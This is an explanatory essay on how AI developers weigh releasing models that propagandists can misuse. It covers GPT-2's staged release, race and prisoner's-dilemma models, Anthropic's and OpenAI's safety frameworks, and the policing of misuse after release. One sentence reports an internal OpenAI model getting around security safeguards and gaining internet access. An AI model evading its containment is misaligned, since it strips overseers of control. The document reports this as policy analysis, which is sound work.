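# How AI developers decide to release capabilities that can be used in influence operations

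## Influence operations, generative AI and what a release decision involves

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they intend. Governments, political factions and firms for hire run these operations against foreign and domestic audiences. Generative AI models, which produce text, images, sound or video on request, can now do much of the work of such an operation. The same models translate documents, tutor students and write software, and most of the abilities they use for these tasks are also useful to propagandists.

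The companies that build these models must therefore make a release decision whenever a new model or feature is ready. They decide whether to make it available, when, to whom and with what safeguards against misuse. Frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build models at or near the highest level of general capability, make the most important of these decisions. Each knows that the others have similar products on the way.

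### The stages of an operation

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as any covert or deceptive effort to influence an audience's opinions, whether the message is true or false and whoever spreads it. Posting a true story counts if the account falsely claims to belong to a local resident. Staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Operators may aim to persuade an audience, stir up people who already agree, or distract attention from another issue.

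Operators begin by choosing an audience, studying what it argues about and settling on themes. A language model can do the background research, summarise what people are posting and draft the strategy. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's model Claude to write the doctrine for their campaigns. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, a Bloomberg story by Drozdiak (2026), Senator Mark Warner is quoted as saying that these tools make it easier to choose target audiences, among other things.

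Operators next create personas, the invented people and outlets that will spread the message. They can use a text model to write names and biographies, and an image model to generate faces of people who don't exist. Some operators build whole institutions. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) describes campaigns that worked through fake journalists and a think tank.

People who worry about AI propaganda usually have the content stage in mind. Language models write and translate comments, headlines and articles. They also remove some of the clues that once helped investigators catch foreign operators, such as a misused idiom, a recurring grammatical mistake or the same paragraph pasted under fifty names. Voice cloning and video generation can make a real person appear to say something they never said. In 2022 a poor-quality fake video showed Ukraine's president,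 Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. A newer possibility is that chatbots can argue with targets individually, adjusting as they go, in more conversations than a human staff could manage.

Distribution requires accounts and people to run them. Models have long helped with the programming, and AI agents, which operate software and complete tasks on their own, can also run the accounts. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that hundreds of agents built on downloadable Chinese models had opened networks of fake accounts and filled them with posts, though the campaigns were crude.

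Finally, operators try to measure what they achieved, to improve the next round and to satisfy whoever pays. Agents could link this stage to the earlier ones by reading a platform's response and changing tactics without waiting for a person. Schroeder (2026), in *IO Factory*, built a simulated platform that runs this whole cycle with up to 100,000 agents. The simulated beliefs that shift are variables the experimenter configured, so the result shows that software can execute and record such a campaign, but it is not evidence that real people would change their minds.

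The effects of influence operations are hard to measure, even for the propagandists running them. Clicks and shares are poor measures of influence, and Goldstein and colleagues point out that intelligence agencies have inflated the impact of their own operations for bureaucratic gain. A few operations have had clear effects, though. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and neither would have happened without it.

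### Producing, persuading and reaching

Producing propaganda, getting it in front of an audience and changing somebody's mind with it are separate achievements, though arguments about AI often treat them as one. An operation can achieve the first without the other two. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five campaigns whose operators had used the company's models to write more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have managed alone. Some generated replies to their own posts to look popular, but none attracted a substantial real audience. No campaign scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of operations from 1 to 6. A score of 2 indicates activity on several platforms that has not spread into genuine communities.

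An operation can also succeed without persuading anyone. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce research from Clemson University that tracked fabricated stories about Zelenskyy through social media and into Google searches. They say Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to influence what people talk about. Operations can reach people outside social media too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), Jessica Brandt recounts that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Texas Senate candidate.

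A developer that confuses the production of misleading content with its reach may restrict the wrong thing. After OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in 2020, it capped the length of the model's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company said it had come to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

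### What the developer decides, and what it can still control

In a release decision, a developer chooses what to publish, when, who can use it and which safeguards to apply. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides what can be published into three groups: the model itself, materials that help outsiders assess its risks (training data, documentation, test results) and materials that help them rebuild it (training code, settings). A developer can publish some of these and withhold others, so a release can fall between fully open and fully closed. Many developers now tie these choices to a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they must do before release if they find them.

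Solaiman arranges the options along a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. Unlike the other levels, staged release is a process over time, in which the developer makes a model available in steps, to more people or in stronger versions, and watches for misuse between steps. A developer can also restrict access to selected users, whether the model is hosted, available through an API or downloadable. The table adapts her gradient to the usual forms of release.

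| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Everything, including whether outsiders know that the model exists |
| Trusted testers | Selected researchers or customers, often under contract | The choice of users, the permitted uses and, if the model stays on its servers, the power to cut access |
| Consumer app | Members of the public, through a simple interface | Filters, usage limits, monitoring, account bans, changes to the model and its withdrawal |
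| Paid API | Programmers and businesses that build their own products on the model | The same measures, with a less direct view of the people who use those products |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | Licence terms, and any training data or code it has kept back |
| Fully open | Anyone, with data and code included | Licence terms, which it can hardly enforce |

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can correct a mistake after release. Meta, for example, took down a public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after users pointed out risks that included disinformation. The developer can also put conditions on use. Goldstein and colleagues list several: asking applicants to state their purpose and cutting them off if they stray from it, capping the number of outputs, or refusing whole classes of request, as OpenAI did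 when it tried to screen out political prompts to its image generator DALL·E 2.

A developer loses most of this control once it lets people download a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model privately, switch off its content filters and train it further for a new purpose. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) contrast GPT-4, which OpenAI offered first to approved developers and then more widely, with BLOOM, whose makers published the weights and code. Further training can adapt an open model to detect malicious activity as readily as to produce harmful content.

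A model can become more widely available than its developer intended. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, beginning with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Testers can also share passwords or files. Solaiman weighs the risk of misuse against the drawbacks of restricting access, which prevents outsiders from auditing systems properly and concentrates power in the few companies able to build them. In her survey of releases from 2018 to 2022, language models were mostly open until one case in 2019, after which restrictions became more common.

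### GPT-2

That case was GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers) that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake content on social media, and spam. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that holding back would limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss the matter.

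The announcement promised a further discussion in six months but set no timetable for release. The term "staged release" first appeared in May, in what MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the releases: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the complete model in November. OpenAI gave four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, and the universities of Oregon and Texas, early access to study the model. The standard contract barred them from sharing it and required them to submit manuscripts for a safety review 30 days before seeking publication.

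Critics objected at once. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that journalists had tried the full model while independent researchers could not, and that OpenAI had listed dangers instead of rigorously assessing the risks. It also rejected the company's comparison with responsible disclosure, the practice of keeping a software flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it, because no vendor could fix society's vulnerability to convincing fake text. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop, so publicity protects people better than secrecy. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), a reply in the same magazine, argued that fake media had never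 been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

Withholding GPT-2 did not stop others from reproducing it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. One student in Munich planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, went ahead with colleagues and released a model of the same size that month, three months before OpenAI did (*OpenGPT-2*, 2019). They had no previous experience in language modelling and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. To train the model, they also built a substitute for the dataset that OpenAI had withheld. In 2023 people were still downloading the substitute close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes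 viral* (2023).

During the months of study, one Cornell test found that 72% of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury group showed that further training could make the model generate propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a working system would probably need to recognise at least 99.9%.

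One reason OpenAI gave for publishing the full GPT-2 model was that readers rated its text only slightly more credible than text from the version it had released three months earlier, in August (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72). This compares only the last two releases, so it is weak evidence about the risk of the whole series.

OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse. This deserves some weight, but not much, because the company had mostly been watching public forums, where it found talk of misuse from people with little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups were far harder to observe. The delay also can't be credited for the lack of evident misuse in the final months, when a comparable model was already free to download. Experience with GPT-3 later complicated the original fear about influence operations. OpenAI stopped hundreds of people who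 were trying to misuse that model for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products.

### Where propaganda can be interrupted

In October 2021 researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University and Stanford brought together 30 specialists to consider what better language models would mean for propaganda. The study by Goldstein and colleagues grew out of that workshop. It treats an AI-assisted operation as a chain with four links. Somebody must build a capable model, the propagandist must get access to it, the output must reach people, and it must affect what they believe. Each link offers a place to intervene:

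- During construction, developers could make a model's output easier to detect, or governments could control the specialised chips.
- At the point of access, developers could restrict use and agree on norms for release.
- During dissemination, platforms could work with AI companies to identify generated text, or require proof that an account belongs to a person.
- At the point of belief, schools and other institutions could teach people to judge what they read.

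"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" argues that no single measure is likely to be enough. Release decisions mainly affect the second link in the chain, access to models, where the paper identifies a collective action problem. Restrictions work best if every provider adopts them, but each provider has a commercial reason not to, and a propagandist turned away by one company can go to another. The paper's assessment of access limits therefore assumes that no developer offers a comparable open model. Even if open models are available, monitoring still denies hostile users some of the savings from using AI, as long as the best restricted models are clearly better than the best open ones.

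Before announcing GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories would publish similar systems, or how soon. Solaiman and colleagues observed that the impact of one publication decision often depends on the decisions of others. Some outsiders doubted that a laboratory should make release decisions alone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted developers to consult a wider circle of researchers and policy experts first. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that a neutral third party choose who gets early access during a staged release.

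A decision-maker could judge a release by how much harm the model could do or by its marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds to what people could already do with other available tools. Marginal risk shrinks as soon as a competitor releases a similar model first. It remains an open question who should decide, and by which test, when a rival is about to release the same thing.

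## The view that competition weakens restraint, so rules must bind every developer

Some people argue that no company should decide alone, because a company that wants more time for safeguards will often release anyway for fear that a rival will release first. They think developers would prefer to be more cautious than competition allows, and that only a rule binding all of them at once would make that possible.

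Many people inside the companies say they face this pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote that no company could risk slowing down alone. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making models act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. These people were worried about losing control of powerful systems, not about propaganda, but the pressure they describe would affect any safeguard that takes time.

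### A two-developer example

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model that can run convincing false personas in dozens of languages. Each can release its model now or delay a few months to build safeguards against its use by propagandists. The table gives invented scores for how well each developer does, counting its profits and anything else its managers care about.

| | B delays | B releases now |
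|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 9 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 9, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If developer B delays, developer A gets 9 by releasing and 6 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 4 by releasing and 2 by delaying. A does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 4 each, although each would have got 6 if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises to delay doesn't solve it, because each developer gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own.

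Suppose a regulator penalizes any developer that releases without safeguards. Releasing early gains a developer 3 points if its rival delays (9 instead of 6) and 2 points if its rival releases (4 instead of 2). A penalty above 3 points outweighs both gains, so both developers delay, get 6 points each and incur no penalty. With a penalty between 2 and 3 points, a developer would still gain by releasing if it expected its rival to delay.

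The penalty must also apply to both developers. If the regulator could impose a penalty of 4 on A but had no power over B, A would delay and B would release. A would end up with 2 points and B with 9, and the unsafe model would still reach propagandists.

The table leaves out harm to the public. Suppose each early release does 5 points of harm to voters and other targets of propaganda. If both developers release early, they get 8 points between them and the public loses 10, whereas if both delay, they get 12 and the public loses nothing. Neither developer bears the harm, so neither has a commercial reason to consider it.

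This harm could persist even if the developers faced no dilemma. If releasing together earned them 7 points each instead of 4, they would gladly release, and the public would still lose 10. Developers might reach an agreement that solves their own problem, but they have much less reason to reach one that protects the public.

### The race models

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first transformative AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the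 level of enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. It also accepts an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), and if µ is at least *en*, the teams choose total safety. If µ = 1, the chance of disaster at maximum enmity is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it is zero.

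More information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67% when both teams know each other's. In that last case the leading team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is barely ahead takes less care than one that is far ahead. Extra competitors usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

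Two of these assumptions fit propaganda poorly, one overstating the incentive to take risks and the other understating it. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner, but several companies share the market for language models and keep releasing new ones, so a company that finishes second loses less than a team in the race would. They also assume that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for its rivals. A developer bears little of the harm from propaganda written with its language model, so it has less reason for caution than those teams do.

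Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, assume conditions closer to the present market, in which several companies compete to stay ahead, no leader is yet entrenched, and moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. The competition need not have an end point. To study a bad case, they treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they believe many would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. This preference makes responsible development a collective action problem.

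Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies to cooperate. Four correspond to numbers in the table above: a large gain if both companies are cautious (6), a small loss for a cautious company whose rival is not (2), a small gain for an incautious company whose rival is cautious (9), and a large shared loss if neither is cautious (4). The remaining condition is trust, which changes nothing in the example because a developer that is certain its rival will delay still does better by releasing.

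A developer's trust in its rival begins to matter if the reward for releasing alone shrinks. Suppose angry customers reduce that reward from 9 to 5. The developer now does best by delaying if its rival delays, and by releasing if its rival releases. It should delay if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to delay.

Neither paper contains data about actual releases. They show how a well-meaning company could have a reason to hurry, but not that any company has cut its safeguards.

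### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has applied the collective action argument to its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

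In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

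Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced version 3.0. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might also be impossible for one company to build.

Anthropic now keeps two lists. One contains the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which are more demanding and which Anthropic says it can't commit to follow alone. Appendix A of the policy connects the two lists with three commitments that depend on competitors:

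- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
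- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. That means it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. The first two commitments apply only to such models. In the two-developer example, Anthropic promises to settle for 6 when its rivals hold back, but does not promise to accept 2 when they don't. It makes no firm promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case in the race models.

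Anthropic has set conditions for relying on its rivals' behaviour. If risk across the industry is high and the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it would add little to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve. OpenAI's framework also has a clause on adjusting to rivals.

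The revisions since February haven't changed this structure. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The company's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as the newest.

None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 concerns influence operations. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. Manipulation appears in the text only as something an AI system might do to its users or testers. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its research on societal impacts and its Usage Policy, which sets rules for what customers may do with its models and covers influence operations. A model could therefore become much better at producing propaganda without reaching any of the four thresholds. The commitment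 to copy a competitor's better safeguards also covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic prioritises.

### Does a conditional promise restrain anyone?

A promise that a company can drop when rivals misbehave may not restrain it, since every company can cite another's conduct. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that only "statements of intent" remain. He acknowledges that version 2 already said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would be adding little to the risk. But he reads that clause as meant for emergencies, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold before its rivals do. He also expects the change to make other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

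Part of his complaint is about trust. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka still thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, provided people hold it accountable for breaking its word.

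In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) explain that Anthropic used to commit to strong future safeguards but reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not follow. It now commits to weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think this makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny, and they doubt that a frank report admitting high risk would bring as much.

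Their overall verdict is still mildly favourable. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the promise in its policy and used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do and the regular risk reports that version 3.0 introduced, though they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

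These replies defend Anthropic's candour well, but they don't answer the objection about restraint. If anything, they support the case for binding rules, because a company that has made safety central to its identity has concluded that it can't keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage unless its rivals do the same. Williams and Freund also see this as a case for rules, and argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic's argument about competition also deserves some suspicion, since a company that wants to release has an interest in believing that its rivals leave it no choice.

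### Where the model may not fit

Developers sometimes hold back without waiting for their rivals. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

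These delays are evidence against the simplest version of the model, in which restraint never benefits a developer, but they don't show much more than that. Neither company delayed because of propaganda. A morning's rise in the share price is little evidence of how much a delay hurts a company over a year, and both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described it in September as the company winning the race, and Armstrong and colleagues' equations predict more caution from a team with a comfortable lead.

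Reputation can reward caution too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees similar effects among customers and in the media. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which suggests that companies don't compete only by cutting corners. But reputation works best when people can trace a harm to its source, and someone who reads a fake post rarely knows which model wrote it.

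Customers may pay for safety, and courts may make unsafe products expensive. Either would lower the reward for early release, as the regulator's penalty does. Askell and colleagues doubt that these pressures are strong enough for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and safety failures often hurt people who never bought the product. They compare such failures to faulty brakes on a car, which endanger pedestrians as well as passengers. Nearly all the victims of propaganda are people who didn't buy the model. The customer may be the propagandist, who would pay more for a model with fewer safeguards, and a voter who has read many fake comments would struggle to prove a loss in court.

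The advantage of moving first may also be smaller than the theory assumes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for regulation to settle. If these benefits of waiting are large, a developer loses little by spending a few more months on safeguards.

Finally, developers face this choice again with every new generation of models. Suppose that A and B expect to play the same game indefinitely, and that each will stop waiting for good once the other has released early. A developer that releases early then gets 9 once and 4 in every later round, instead of 6 in every round. Waiting is worthwhile if a developer values each round at least 60% as much as the one before. This could sustain restraint without a regulator, but only if each developer can see what the other has done. A rival can see a release date much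 more easily than the quality of the monitoring behind it. Developers could agree to share such information, although Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter them.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for governments to set rules. OpenAI argued in June 2026 that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine them, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The same month, Amodei called for a law requiring tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A law limited to those four risks would protect a developer that delays a model over biological weapons from being undercut by its rivals, but it would not protect one that delays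 a model over propaganda.

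## The view that misuse for propaganda is best policed after release

OpenAI thinks a developer should deal with propaganda mainly after release, by watching how people use a model and banning those who misuse it. Until April 2025, however, its rules could also have stopped it from releasing a model that was too persuasive.

### Persuasion in the 2023 framework

OpenAI's first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical on each risk, before and after adding safeguards. It could deploy a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower.

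Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a long conversation or a polished podcast, but a model can produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore defined each level of its persuasion scale by the kind of human persuasion that a model could match cheaply.

| Level | What the model can produce | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
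| Medium | Content about as persuasive as a typical newspaper op-ed or a conversation with an average person | The effect resembles hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy |

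GPT-4o, a model OpenAI launched in May 2024, only just reached a medium score for persuasion. According to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published that August, researchers compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers, and measured how far each changed people's opinions on political topics. The model was not more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. Its voice scored low. A medium score did not restrict release, but the next level up would have blocked it unless safeguards brought the score back down. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had reached medium by April 2025.

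### The five criteria

That month OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

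OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It pointed to its work on provenance marking, which uses labels, metadata or hidden signals to show that AI made or altered something. It had joined the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for such marks, and supported state legislation in Florida and California. These marks can warn a viewer that a video is synthetic, but they do little about a fake persona that posts short comments, because text loses its metadata when somebody copies and pastes it.

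Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company says persuasion doesn't fit these criteria. It mentions its definition of severe harm but doesn't address each criterion separately.

Persuasion most clearly fails the test of severity, largely because OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A foreign operation that tipped a national election could do great damage without meeting either threshold. Propaganda might also help to start a war, but the model would be one cause among many.

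To count as plausible, a risk needs an identifiable causal path from the model to severe harm. OpenAI described such a path in 2023, writing that a highly persuasive model could change the results of elections. Persuasion therefore meets the requirement if a corrupted election counts as severe harm, but if only deaths and financial losses count, the causal path is longer and more speculative.

The GPT-4o experiment shows that researchers can measure how much a text changes opinions, but the criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. An opinion test can't show whether a propagandist could get the text to voters, or whether the change would last until they voted.

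A net new harm is one that nobody could have caused with the tools of about 2021. Propaganda is much older than that, and the Internet Research Agency ran false personas with human staff in 2016. But OpenAI's wording also covers harms that are new in scale, cost or the kind of actor who can cause them. A handful of people holding individual conversations with hundreds of thousands of voters would be new in all three ways, so persuasion probably meets the definition.

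The last criterion requires a harm that people feel immediately or that nobody can feasibly remedy. Persuasion usually doesn't meet it, because most influence operations work slowly, platforms can remove the accounts, and journalists can expose the deception. A convincing fake recording released the night before a close vote might meet it, since the result would be very hard to undo.

OpenAI doesn't track a risk that fails any one of its five criteria. But it also created a list of Research Categories for capabilities that fail the criteria and could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The list includes nuclear and radiological risks but not persuasion. Failing the criteria can't explain why persuasion was left out, because the list is for risks that fail them.

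### The argument for waiting

The Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes several critics of the change and one safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought it reasonable. The researcher, who asked not to be named, said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a less clearly defined risk than a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

The ability to persuade is also useful. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A test of persuasion would give high scores both to a model that does this well and to one that spreads the theories. Often the text itself is harmless, and the deception lies in who posts it and under what name. A developer can't observe that in a laboratory, but after release it may be able to see forty accounts requesting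 comments written as if by forty fictional Texans. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 also supports policing misuse after release, because the company had prepared for long misleading articles and then encountered a much wider range of misuse.

OpenAI restated its position in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. The document sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after deployment may work better than testing models beforehand.

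This argument assumes that the developer keeps the model on its own servers. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats releasing a model's weights as a reason to test again, but only for the tracked risks. If OpenAI released the weights of a very persuasive model, the framework would not require the company to test its persuasiveness first, and the company could not monitor private copies afterwards.

### From a signal to a ban

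Policing misuse after release starts with detecting it. OpenAI lists several ways it does this, including automated monitoring, reports from employees and users, tips from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Automated classifiers can search far more conversations than people could read, and human reviewers then examine what the classifiers flag. Companies also use each other's findings. In August 2024, OpenAI found a group of ChatGPT accounts working for an Iranian operation, partly because Microsoft had published a report on the same network, which it called Storm-2035.

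Staff next assess how serious the case is and investigate its cause, scope and effects. For an influence operation, they look for related accounts and match what those accounts generated to material elsewhere online. OpenAI's report on the Iranian case describes articles on five websites that posed as American news outlets, and comments posted through a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram.

Investigators then try to establish who is responsible. Operators hide their locations, and a government may hire a private firm to run the operation, so investigators compare the accounts' behaviour and websites with those of known operations. OpenAI could link the Iranian accounts to Storm-2035 because Microsoft had already described it. A developer doesn't need to know who is responsible before acting, since running fake personas breaks its rules whoever is paying.

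OpenAI can then ban the accounts, but the operators' earlier posts stay online, and the operators may come back under new names or switch to another company's model. OpenAI can't remove a post from X, so it must share what it has learned with those who can. In the Iranian case, it passed intelligence to others in the industry, to the government and to political campaigns.

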